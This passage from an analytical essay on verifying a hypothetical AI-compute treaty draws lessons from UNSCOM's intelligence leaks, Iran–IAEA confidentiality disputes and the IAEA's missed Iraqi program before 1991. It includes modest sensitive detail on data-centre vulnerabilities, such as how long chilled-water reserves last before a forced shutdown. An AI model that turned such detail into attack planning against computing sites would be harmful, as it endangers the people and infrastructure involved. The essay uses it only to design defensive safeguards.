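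In the North Korean design, every point on the map has its own entry, even if nothing is there. If American officials suspected a site, they could ask about its coordinates, and North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there. An undeclared site would lead to a special inspection.

The same method would suit A's record of its chips' work. The quarter's 259 million chip-hours would need a tree of 28 levels, so proving that one of them belonged to the record would take less than a kilobyte of fingerprints. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping users' data for a month would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model. To protect privacy, they also propose deleting the data within days where possible, but this would conflict with keeping evidence for a dispute years later.

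A seal proves that nobody has changed a record since A sealed it, but A could have sealed a false record. The fingerprint function behind the seal may also be broken eventually. Researchers have broken SHA-1, an older function, by producing two different documents with the same fingerprint. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several functions, so that the seal holds as long as one of them remains unbroken.

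The two states would find it harder to agree on who may open the evidence. Rowstron's auditor writes a full log of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the inspected party can unlock it. This protects A against a false accusation, because A can open the log to show what the auditor saw. It doesn't help B if A wrongly received a clean certificate, since A would have no reason to open the log. A fairer arrangement would split the key among A, the certifier and a third party, so that any two could open the log. A might fear that the other two would work together against it, so the treaty would have to limit what they could open and on what grounds. If A blocked a permitted opening, the certifier could withdraw A's clean certificate.

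Sealed evidence works best for disputes about A's declared chips, because a challenger can name a particular site and hour. It cannot help with a hidden data centre that was never recorded.

### Fixed dates, so that silence is informative

A party may have innocent reasons for silence, although in theory any party that could prove good news would do so, and everyone would take silence as bad news. *Test Design*, a version of the paper by DeMarzo and colleagues, gives the example of a student on the job market who will mention a journal's encouraging reply but may hide a rejection. Employers cannot tell a rejected paper from one never submitted. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, show that a profit-seeking certifier may even prefer to leave some sellers without information about their own goods, in which case the market learns only part of the truth.

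The same could happen if A controlled when its certificate appeared, because it could publish clean results and withhold failed ones. If nothing else ever caused a delay, B could infer as much from silence as from a failed certificate, and the chance of a breach would be 80 per cent. If technical problems also delayed 30 per cent of certificates, whatever the result, A could pass off a withheld failure as a technical delay, and silence would imply a chance of only 39 per cent.

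A fixed date removes most of that shelter. The treaty could require the certifier to publish one of its three answers on 30 April for the quarter ending in March, and treat a missing answer as "unable to conclude". Harack and colleagues propose a stricter rule for sealed containers of AI chips. If a container loses contact with its monitors for more than an agreed number of seconds, its owner would have to bring it in for reinspection.

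It also matters who asks for the certificate. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that if a seller is responsible for obtaining certification, buyers can read its absence as a sign of low quality, whereas if buyers are responsible, they learn nothing about the product from its absence. An AI treaty should therefore make A responsible for having a certificate on the due date. A should also be worse off if it discloses nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that a sender who might lack evidence can still persuade, as long as disclosing nothing brings the sender's worst outcome and the chance of lacking evidence is low enough.

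The remaining choice is how often to report. B would want short intervals, because A's chips could finish a forbidden run in under six hours and A could use the resulting model for months before a quarterly certificate exposed it. A would probably want longer intervals, since older data is less sensitive. Frequent reports also produce more false alarms. If each report had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest A would have a 19 per cent chance of at least one failed certificate a year with quarterly reports, and a 93 per cent chance with weekly ones.

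The certifier could require a second, independent test before announcing a weekly failure. That would cut the yearly chance of a false accusation to about 12 per cent, but it would also cut the chance of catching a breach confined to a single week from 80 to 64 per cent. Two nuclear powers might reasonably accept that loss, provided the certifier published both figures.

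## Keeping inspections from supplying an attacker with targets

However little a certifier publishes, its staff, files and equipment hold much more, and State A will worry about where the rest might go. Targeting intelligence can pass from an inspection to an attacker through four channels:

- A government can place spies on the inspection team or hide its own devices among the inspectors' equipment.
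- Staff members, or governments that receive the findings, can pass on secrets.
- An intelligence service can steal the inspecting body's files.
- The body's legitimate reports can reveal where things are and how well protected they are.

American officials have admitted that their government used inspections in Iraq for its own intelligence purposes. Most of the evidence about the other channels comes from Iran and is much more disputed.

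### American eavesdropping through UNSCOM

*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) describes an eavesdropping operation from the accounts of American and UN officials. By 1995 the UNSCOM inspectors had learned that Iraq was moving evidence out of buildings shortly before they arrived. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine officer on the staff, suggested listening to the radio traffic of the units responsible. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who then ran UNSCOM, approved the operation in 1996. Inspectors carried commercial scanners and tape recorders into Iraq, recorded the coded transmissions, and sent the tapes to Britain, Israel and the United States. The tapes contained warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were coming. Decoding took too long to help during a visit, but it showed the inspectors how Iraq hid evidence.

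The same units also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same radio frequencies to do it, so anyone listening for hidden weapons would also learn about the president's security. Ekeus told members of the Security Council this in early 1997.

In March 1998 the United States took over the listening. It installed automatic receivers that sent the signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), its eavesdropping service. The NSA chose the frequencies, decoded the signals and returned partial transcripts. At UNSCOM, only Richard Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could read them. American officials said they had made the change because Iraqis might harm an inspector caught with a scanner. Ritter said Washington wanted sole control of the results.

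The story broke on 6 January 1999 in the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe*. The *Globe*'s *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) quoted Ritter, who had resigned the previous August, as saying that the Americans had "bullied their way in" and were giving UNSCOM nothing back. Butler called the claim that he had handed the Americans the operation "completely false" and, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), insisted that UNSCOM had accepted help only for disarmament. Secretary-General Kofi Annan's spokesman said that his office had "only rumours" (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999). This was a weak denial, since the spokesman also said that Annan did not supervise UNSCOM and could not see American intelligence.

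Within two days, American officials had confirmed much of the story to Lippman and Gellman. They acknowledged that Washington had kept some of the intercepts, including material that might help destabilise Saddam's government. They described this as a bonus from a legitimate operation and said it had proved of little value. Butler may still have been telling the truth about UNSCOM's own purposes, because the United States could use the intercepts for something else without UNSCOM's help.

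Whether Washington also withheld material the inspectors needed is still in dispute. American officials said they had cut off only Ritter, partly because of an investigation into whether he had improperly given secrets to Israel. UNSCOM could not check this for itself. At one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans took them to NSA headquarters to look at the raw material.

On 2 March 1999, the *Washington Post* reported a more serious allegation, that American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, this operation differed from the other because UNSCOM did not know about it and it targeted Iraqi military communications unrelated to banned weapons. The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly. Annan, Butler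 and Ekeus said they had known nothing about it, as one would expect if the story was true. The report is credible because the newspaper cited knowledgeable American officials, but no government confirmed it at the time.

Ritter made further claims that are harder to assess. One was that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have organised it. CBS News noted that Ritter did not offer proof of everything he alleged. Vest and Madsen (1999) found almost no consistency in which agencies newspapers blamed or which techniques they described.

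### From inspection folders to bombing targets

On 16 December 1998 the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes on Iraq, called Operation Desert Fox. William Arkin (1999), in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, studied the target list and consulted almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. The list had seven categories:

| Category | Targets | Hit |
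|---|---|---|
| Air defences | 34 | 24 |
| Command and control, including palaces | 20 | 18 |
| Security units linked to banned weapons | 18 | 18 |
| Weapons industry and production | 12 | 12 |
| Republican Guard | 9 | 9 |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 |
| Economic | 1 | 1 |

Arkin counted 49 of the 100 targets as parts of the regime, such as palaces, secret police offices and guard barracks, and only 13 as related to banned weapons. He reports that UNSCOM's "mission folders", prepared for inspecting particular buildings, became the basis of the folders that pilots and missile crews used. The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, had insisted on bombing only sites that planners could identify with great confidence, and an inspector's file on a building helps provide that confidence. Installations associated with protecting Saddam made up a fifth of the 1998 list, whereas the United States had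 attacked only two of them in 1991.

Arkin's sources are anonymous, but his account is specific and fits the target list. The list alone would be weaker evidence, since the United States also had satellites and had bombed some of the same palaces in 1991. Lynch, writing eleven days before Arkin, thought it unclear whether planners had used the intercepts, but there is better evidence that they used the folders. The inspections probably did supply targets, although nobody has shown publicly which buildings the Americans needed them to find.

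UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. The spying was not the only cause, since Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October (*UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Arms Control Today). But UNSCOM lost support it badly needed because of the revelations. Diplomats told Crossette (1999, *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*) that the revelations could also endanger other UN disarmament work. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, so the United States lost almost four years of inspections in a country it strongly suspected of cheating.

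### UNMOVIC and the problem of tips

UNSCOM relied heavily on experts lent by governments. Its inspectors signed a contract never to reveal what they found, even to their own governments, but the lent experts still depended on those governments for their careers. After the scandal, France asked for a system that did not use lent officials, and in March 1999 a UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible.

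The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. The UN employed UNMOVIC's inspectors and paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue, and the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. Blix accepted intelligence from governments about where to look, but insisted that they get no secret findings in return.

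An intelligence agency has less reason to help on these terms. It must also worry about its sources, since a tip about a particular building may reveal who supplied the tip. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) quotes Gordon Oehler, a former CIA official, as saying that opening secret information to the French, Chinese and Russians "would kill it".

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson explain in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) why governments share intelligence with international bodies. A government that has discovered a violation wants others to act on it but fears exposing how it found out. If an international body can keep a secret, the government can give it the evidence to check without publishing anything. Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence given to the IAEA and found that governments shared more after the agency improved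 its protection of such material. The number of suspected nuclear facilities also fell. Much else changed in the same period, including the end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's secret program, so better secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Carnegie and Carson also warn that this arrangement gives well-informed governments a subtle influence over the inspectors. Iran makes the same complaint more bluntly in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), objecting that the agency's case against it rested on documents from Israel, which Iran accused of sabotage and of killing its scientists. Even when an inward-only rule prevents inspectors from informing an enemy, the enemy can still direct them to the places it most wants examined. If the results then appear in a report, the enemy also learns whether its tip was right.

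UNMOVIC's inspectors had no scandal like UNSCOM's, but they worked in Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 invasion, too short a time to show that the rules would have held. UNMOVIC also used American U-2 spy planes, and the American crews knew what they had photographed despite its rule about secret findings.

### Did the IAEA help Iran's attackers?

Iran has long accused the IAEA of helping assassins kill Iranian scientists. In January 2012, after the fourth such killing in two years, an Iranian diplomat told the United Nations that the killers might have used the agency's interviews with scientists, as well as UN sanctions lists. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* reports that on 10 June 2025 the Iranian news agency Fars quoted an Iranian intelligence source who said the IAEA had secretly passed Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of scientists who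 were later assassinated. The proof was supposedly in an archive that Iranian agents had taken from Israel.

An Iranian outlet published a first batch of the documents later that week. They were mostly correspondence by Merav Zafary-Odiz, a former Israeli envoy to the IAEA, about an academic panel discussion on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East. Ynetnews' *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reported that they did not appear to deal directly with Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* found no concrete evidence of collusion in them. Both outlets are hostile to the Iranian government, but correspondence about a panel discussion would not prove collusion in any case.

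Iran may well have obtained more substantial material. The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site* reports that Grossi said the seized information seemed to refer to Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the IAEA monitors. That would support Iran's claim to have stolen Israeli secrets, but not its claim that the IAEA gave Iranian secrets to Israel.

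Israel had other ways to find the names. In 2007 the Security Council publicly listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in Iran's nuclear work, in a sanctions resolution, and assassins killed him in 2020. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. A leak from the IAEA is still possible, but the killings are not evidence of one.

One dispute over inspectors' handling of papers is better documented because both sides agree on the basic facts. On 14 May 2025 two inspectors visited Fordow, an enrichment plant built inside a mountain. They had used pages of a design questionnaire that described part of the interior, and they took these to Vienna when they should have left them in the agency's workroom at the plant. The agency expressed regret and returned the pages to Iran on 26 May, less than a month before the United States bombed Fordow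 on 22 June.

In August Iran called the removal a breach of its safeguards agreement and withdrew its approval of both inspectors. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls the withdrawal unjustified, because the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and nobody had breached confidentiality. But the agency was judging its own staff, and Iran could not know who had seen the pages during those twelve days. No evidence shows that the pages reached an attacker, and someone concealing a leak would be unlikely to return them promptly. The incident shows how easily a rule that documents must stay on site can fail, even with experienced inspectors.

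### Files stolen from the inspectors

The best-supported allegation of theft from the IAEA is against Iran. On 31 May 2025 the agency told member governments it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation* reports that Grossi said the matter went back several years. Grossi denied that the documents were Iranian originals that Israel had seized and passed to the agency, explaining that the agency holds its own assessments as well as documents from member states.

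Iran called the accusation slander and said the agency had offered no proof. The agency has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot check the finding. If it is right, the theft helped an inspected state learn what the inspectors suspected, and no attacker gained from it. But a foreign intelligence service that wanted targets could try to steal the same files. A thief might also find out which governments had supplied information, and those governments would then be less willing to supply more.

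### Reports that describe a target

An attacker may not need a spy or a thief if the inspectors' official reports contain enough detail. Iran has complained about this for years. In December 2020 its ambassador in Vienna, Kazem Gharibabadi, threatened legal action over a leaked IAEA report on centrifuges at the underground plant at Natanz. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, he objected that the reports were too detailed and that they reached the press before the agency released them. In September 2026 Iran claimed that earlier breaches of confidentiality had helped saboteurs (IRNA, *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage*, 2026).

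A leak to the press is easy to show because newspapers quote the report, but connecting a leak to an attack is much harder. Iran's main sites were already well known. Western leaders publicly revealed Fordow in 2009, before any inspector had been inside. The IAEA's figures showed what each plant did and how much enriched uranium Iran had, which could have helped an attacker decide which sites mattered most. But Israel and the United States had their own intelligence, and no public evidence shows that the IAEA's reports changed their choice of targets.

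Officials can also describe a target in their public remarks. On 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing, Iran's nuclear chief Mohammad Eslami wrote to Grossi to protest a public comment that a "very, very destructive force" would be needed to affect a site. The IAEA circulated the letter in July in another *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Military planners are unlikely to have relied on this remark, but it concerned how hard the site was to destroy, which a safeguards inspector has no need to discuss in public.

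Keeping a location from the inspectors does not necessarily protect it. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about its new enrichment plant at Isfahan. It was due to show inspectors the plant the next day, when the bombing began, and the agency still cannot locate it. Reuters reported that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, and Iran has said that the plant was attacked. If they are right, the attackers either found the plant without the inspectors' help or hit it by accident while bombing the tunnels.

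### How Iran's inspections ended

Iran's fear of leaks has damaged the inspections whether or not the leaks occurred. The main events were these:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 June 2025 | Israel attacks, and the IAEA stops its inspections. It withdraws all its inspectors by the end of the month |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran enacts a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decides that certain conditions have been met |
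| 14 August 2025 | Iran proposes that the IAEA ask for each visit to an undamaged site separately |
| 9 September 2025 | Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agree in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections |
| 20 November 2025 | The IAEA's Board asks for reports on the location of Iran's uranium, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement the same day |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again |

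In November 2026, Iran refused to discuss inspections under threat of attack and objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. It stressed to the IAEA that such information must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited", according to the Associated Press. Eslami accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026)). The foreign ministry called the repeated press leaks a structural and intentional flaw in how the agency was run (Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026)). Neither Eslami nor the ministry is reported to have given evidence that the IAEA had leaked anything on purpose.

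The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's statement that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from entering the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power plant. Inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month, but by then they had not seen Iran's for about seventeen months.

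Iran may be using the fear of leaks as an excuse to hide uranium, but the threats and the reward would have given an honest government a reason to refuse too. Either way, the attacks have reduced what the attackers can learn from inspectors about the material they feared most.

### What an inspector could learn at an AI site

State A has declared its twelve data centres, and satellites can photograph them, so their coordinates are no secret. A visit could give B more useful information about how to disable them:

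| Feature | What satellites can show | What a visit could add | What the certifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Lines, substations and generators | Which supply feeds which hall, how much spare capacity there is, how long the fuel lasts | Current readings from the chips, but no plan of the site's wiring |
| Cooling | Rooftop chillers and cooling towers | Pump layout, water reserves and control software | Perhaps the total heat output, as a check on declared activity |
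| Staff | Car parks and traffic | Names, duties, shifts and guard routines | Some people to interview |
| Network links | Little, except trenches during construction | Cable entry points, equipment models and software versions | Every link that could carry data out |

Some details, such as a site's cooling reserve, matter to an attacker but hardly at all to a certifier. Suppose one of A's sites produces 10 megawatts of heat and has a reserve tank with 100 cubic metres of chilled water. If the chillers fail, the water can absorb about 4.2 billion joules while it warms by 10 degrees, which is about seven minutes of the site's heat. If B learned these figures, it would know that it had to stop the chillers for longer than seven minutes to force a shutdown. With ten such tanks, A's engineers would have more than an hour to respond.

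Network links are harder to protect because the certifier has to know about all of them. If it missed one, A could use that link to send data out unnoticed. But a full list of connections and software versions would greatly help hackers, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that wants to stop a rival's AI project to begin with cyberattacks. The certifier could check each cable on site and take away only a sealed record that the list was complete.

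B could also learn from the certifier's records which sites hold copies of A's best model. Like Iran's uranium, the model could survive the bombing of known buildings if A kept another copy elsewhere, so B would want to know where every copy was. A might be more anxious to hide those locations than the address of any data centre.

### Safeguards and their price

A certifier would do well to employ its own inspectors, as UNMOVIC did, and to accept none on loan from A or B. It might also exclude citizens of both countries, though it would then lose access to many of the people who know most about AI hardware. A could also have the right to reject individual inspectors, as states already do under IAEA agreements, but rejections can make inspections less effective. In May 2025 the IAEA complained that Iran had made safeguards less effective by rejecting experienced inspectors. Iran replied that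 losing a few hardly mattered when 125 were assigned to its case.

The fewer people who can read the full files, the lower the chance of a leak. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in any year. With 40 readers, the chance of at least one leak is 33 per cent in a year and 87 per cent over five years. With ten, it is about 10 per cent in a year and 40 per cent over five. Even a much lower rate would matter in a large inspectorate. UNSCOM used more than 7,000 inspectors in seven years, so one spy in a thousand would have meant seven spies. The certifier could also divide the files so that nobody could read the details of more than one site, but a violation spread across several sites might then be missed because only someone who could compare them would see it.

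Equipment from B creates another risk, because it gives the technicians who install and repair it a reason to be on site. The certifier should buy its own devices and let A examine them, although this would give A a chance to tamper with them. It should also keep papers and recordings in a locked room at the data centre and let A's guards check that inspectors carry nothing else out. Such a check would probably have caught the Fordow pages. However, a guard who reads an inspector's notes may learn what the inspector suspects.

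B will want to give the certifier tips about where to look, but it will hold them back if a visit might expose an informant. Random visits can hide which visits came from tips. If the certifier inspects ten buildings each quarter, two because of tips and eight chosen by lot, A can infer only a 20 per cent chance that any given visit came from a tip. The random visits take up staff time, but they also deter cheating. B should learn nothing about the result of its tip beyond the certifier's normal conclusion, though this may make B's intelligence agencies less willing to share tips.

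Even a report of a violation can leave out where it took place. It could state that A carried out a forbidden training run and how large the run was, without identifying the hall or describing its defences. The same rule should cover interviews the certifier's director gives. Without the location, B could not check the accusation itself, so it would have to trust the certifier most when the stakes were highest.

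A treaty should also cover rewards for information, since an offer like the American one could tempt an inspector as easily as an Iranian engineer. B could promise not to pay for information about inspected sites, but a complete ban would discourage genuine whistleblowers. A reasonable compromise would be to let the certifier pay whistleblowers who bring their evidence to it first.

A and B also need to decide beforehand what happens if A alleges a leak or comes under threat. The IAEA holds that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, while Iran says that attacks made normal inspections impossible. An AI treaty could let A postpone visits for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while an independent panel investigated. Sensors would keep running and sealed records would still be kept. A could invent a leak to gain 30 days for cheating, so the certifier would have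 to answer "unable to conclude" for any period that the remaining equipment could not cover.

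## When a clean report is wrong

An inspectorate that keeps every secret it learns can still do harm by giving false assurance, a clean report about a state that is breaking the rule. Iraq before 1991 is the standard example. For about ten years, the IAEA checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order, while Iraq spent more than $1 billion on secret efforts to enrich uranium for a bomb.

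### What inspectors saw at Tuwaitha

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Under its safeguards agreement it declared four main facilities, all at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad: a Soviet-supplied research reactor called IRT-5000, a small French one called Tammuz-2, a fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992), who led one of the later inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that inspectors came twice a year. They visited little more than a quarter of the site and had no routine right to enter the other buildings.

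The most dangerous item on Iraq's list was reactor fuel made of highly enriched uranium. Albright (1997), a former member of the inspection teams, gives the quantities in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. The weights are for the uranium before any use in a reactor:

| Fuel | Initial enrichment | Uranium | Fuel elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tammuz-2, unused | 93 per cent | 0.4 kg | 1 |
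| Tammuz-2, lightly used | 93 per cent | 11.9 kg | 38 |
| IRT-5000, unused | 80 per cent | 13.7 kg | 68 |
| IRT-5000, heavily used | 80 per cent | 13.5 kg | 68 |
| Total | 84 per cent on average | 39.5 kg | 175 |

Iraq's fuel contained about 33 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Iraq owned this material legally, so safeguards could help only if inspectors noticed quickly when it was moved.

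Public reports on Iraq were favorable. Milhollin (1993) told the US Congress in *Testimony* that the IAEA had consistently rated Iraq's compliance as "exemplary". Milhollin was a severe critic of the agency but agreed that Iraq had cooperated well at the places inspectors visited. Other governments were content too. According to the IAEA's record of its 1990 General Conference, one delegate noted "with great satisfaction" that the agency had detected no sign of diversion anywhere in 1989.

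The last inspection before the war took place in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Douglas Hogg, a British minister, told Parliament that the IAEA had announced on 27 November that all material under safeguards could be accounted for (Hansard 1990). A week after Hogg's statement, another member asked whether the government would seek a report on how reliable the inspection had been. Hogg replied, "No; we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures" (Hansard 1990).

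### The plan to divert the fuel

The IAEA's announcement was true, but in mid-August Iraq's leaders had ordered their engineers to turn the same fuel into a bomb within six months. Iraq later admitted that it had meant to divert the fuel after the November inspection, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

The engineers converted a building at Tuwaitha to dissolve the fuel and recover its uranium. By mid-January 1991 they had tested the equipment and cut the ends off one unused fuel element. The American-led bombing began on 17 January and destroyed the building before they had extracted any uranium.

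Iraq had planned to process one fuel element a day, starting with the unused and lightly used fuel because it was the least radioactive. There were 107 of those elements, so if work had started on 17 January and continued without interruption, it would have finished in early May and yielded about 22 kilograms of uranium-235. If the IAEA had kept to two visits a year, the next was due around late May. Inspectors would have found the fuel missing, but only after Iraq had recovered most of the uranium it needed. They would probably still have discovered this before Iraq could build a bomb. Inspectors later judged that Iraq could not have finished one before the middle of 1991, and perhaps not until the end of the year, because it had not solved several design problems.

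### What turned up after the war

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare everything and let inspectors go almost anywhere. The first IAEA team arrived in May 1991 and soon found most of the declared material. Iraqi staff had moved some of the fuel during the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where.

The rest of Tuwaitha was more worrying. Somebody had stripped the undeclared buildings of equipment and wrecked some of them further after the bombs fell. In recollections published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, a former inspector describes a huge development area behind the site's earth banks that "no one had touched before". At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq said it had been making electrical transformers, but the team noticed that the plant's power supply was far larger than such work would need.

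The explanation was electromagnetic enrichment. A machine fires a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply, so it lands in a separate collector. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and later published much of the technology. Few people expected anyone to revive it, because it uses enormous magnets and a lot of electricity. In June a second team was arguing with guards at the front gate of a military camp when two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw trucks leaving by the back. Two others chased the trucks and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. In July Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enrichment.

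| Place | Secret work | Iraq's declared goal | Progress by January 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha | Enrichment research and recovery of uranium from the declared fuel | A first bomb within six months | Recovery equipment ready |
| Tarmiya | Electromagnetic enrichment | 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year | At least a year late |
| Ash Sharqat | A copy of Tarmiya | 15 kg a year | Still waiting for its machines |
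| Rashdiya and Al Furat | Gas centrifuges | 10 kg a year from 1,000 machines | A few years from a working plant |

Iraq also had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The inspectors had tracked 39.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium but did not know about this stock, which was ten thousand times heavier, though much less dangerous. Iraq had also secretly separated a few grams of plutonium. According to an IAEA chronology, the agency's Board concluded in 1991 that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement.

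Estimates of how close Iraq had come to a bomb vary. Milhollin cites two former inspectors who thought that in August 1990 Iraq was 18 to 30 months from producing enough material for one. Albright, allowing for the trouble Iraq was having with its machines, estimates that Iraq would have produced enough material for its first bomb in about 1995, but calls the estimate speculative.

Inspectors still made errors even with wide powers. In 1991 defectors named Rashdiya, the headquarters of Iraq's centrifuge program, but inspectors paid it only a cursory visit that summer and missed its importance. Iraq went on denying the site's importance until August 1995. That month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, fled the country, and Iraq hurried to release documents before he could talk.

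### Why the reports had been clean

Much of the blame lies with the IAEA's mandate. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, explains that member states had implicitly asked the agency only to make sure nobody misused known facilities. They had given it neither the political support nor the money to look for secret ones.

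The mandate is only part of the explanation, because the agreements did allow the IAEA to request a "special inspection" anywhere it had reason to suspect nuclear work. The agency never used this power to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, attributes this to a shared assumption that states which had joined the NPT would keep their word. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, calls this a mistake of "the whole community", which is fairly candid but also spreads the blame. On the same assumption, the IAEA allocated routine inspections mainly by how much nuclear material a country had, so much of the effort went to Japan, Germany and Canada.

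Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA at the time, blamed a lack of intelligence about Iraq's program. "I'm not ready to accept that this was a failure of the system," he said in an interview quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*. He added that inspectors could not search every kilometre of a country, and that American intelligence had missed the program too. He was right about the Americans. CNS's *Iraqi Nuclear Abstracts*, a digest of press reports from 1991, cites an American official who said that US agencies had never seen evidence of any Iraqi centrifuges. It also includes an article in which Albright and a colleague reported that officials and experts in several countries thought Iraq was five to ten years from a bomb.

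But Baute says that by the late 1980s open sources contained quite a few clues, which the IAEA could have combined if it had been set up to do so. An agency that checks only declared material has little reason to collect evidence about anything else, so the narrow mandate partly caused the shortage of intelligence.

Milhollin suspects a worse motive. The IAEA also promotes nuclear power, and catching a country cheating would show that nobody should have sold it a reactor. That conflict of interest is real, but Milhollin gives no example of an official suppressing a finding about Iraq, and inspectors can miss what is in a building simply because they never enter it.

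Finally, readers mistakenly took "no diversion of declared material" to mean that Iraq had no weapons program, when it covered only the material Iraq had listed. Iraq encouraged this misreading. In February 1991 its ambassador to the IAEA called the bombing of the two inspected reactors a "major blow to the credibility of the safeguards regime". Clearer wording would not have helped inspectors find Tarmiya, but Parliament could have learned from it how much of Tuwaitha they had never entered.

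### The repairs

The IAEA began with changes that its existing agreements allowed. States used to have until 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant to describe the plant's design. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked for the design as soon as a state decides to build. Inspectors also began taking environmental samples. They wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the uranium in single specks of dust. Natural uranium has a fixed share of uranium-235, so a speck with a higher share shows that somebody enriched uranium nearby or brought enriched uranium in from elsewhere.

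At the end of 1993 the agency drew these ideas together in Programme 93+2, named after its starting year and the two years it was supposed to take. The programme separated measures the agency could adopt at once from those that needed new legal authority (IAEA, 2015). The second group became the Additional Protocol of 1997. The protocol's most direct answer to Tuwaitha is short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site. States must also report the manufacture of sensitive equipment, such as centrifuge parts, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material.

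These reforms would have made Iraq's program much harder to hide, especially at Tuwaitha. They would have helped less at Tarmiya, because a state that is hiding a plant will not send in the design early, and inspectors can only wipe surfaces in places they have a reason to visit. In 2014 the IAEA made more than 2,700 inspections and design checks worldwide but used its access rights under the Additional Protocol only 78 times. There may have been few questions to settle, but the figures show that most of the work still takes place at declared sites. A state can also decline to sign the Protocol.

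Small-scale work is harder still to find. Albright calls the monitoring of Iraq in the 1990s the most stringent nuclear inspection program ever, yet its designers did not expect it to find theoretical studies, laboratory research or a single centrifuge. The IAEA warned that "no indication" of forbidden activity is not the same as "non-existence", according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports by FAS, an American scientists' group. In 1998 the agency repeated that trying to prove the absence of easily hidden things always leaves some uncertainty.

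The false assurance of 1990 also did lasting damage to the agency's credibility. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor as head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that 247 inspections at 147 sites had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded that month, and their own search later confirmed that he was right. Baute thinks governments had forgotten what inspectors achieved in the 1990s, partly because the IAEA published its results in dull technical reports. That may be true, but officials also had good reason to remember that the agency's clean report in 1990 had been badly misleading.

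### Syria's incomplete declaration

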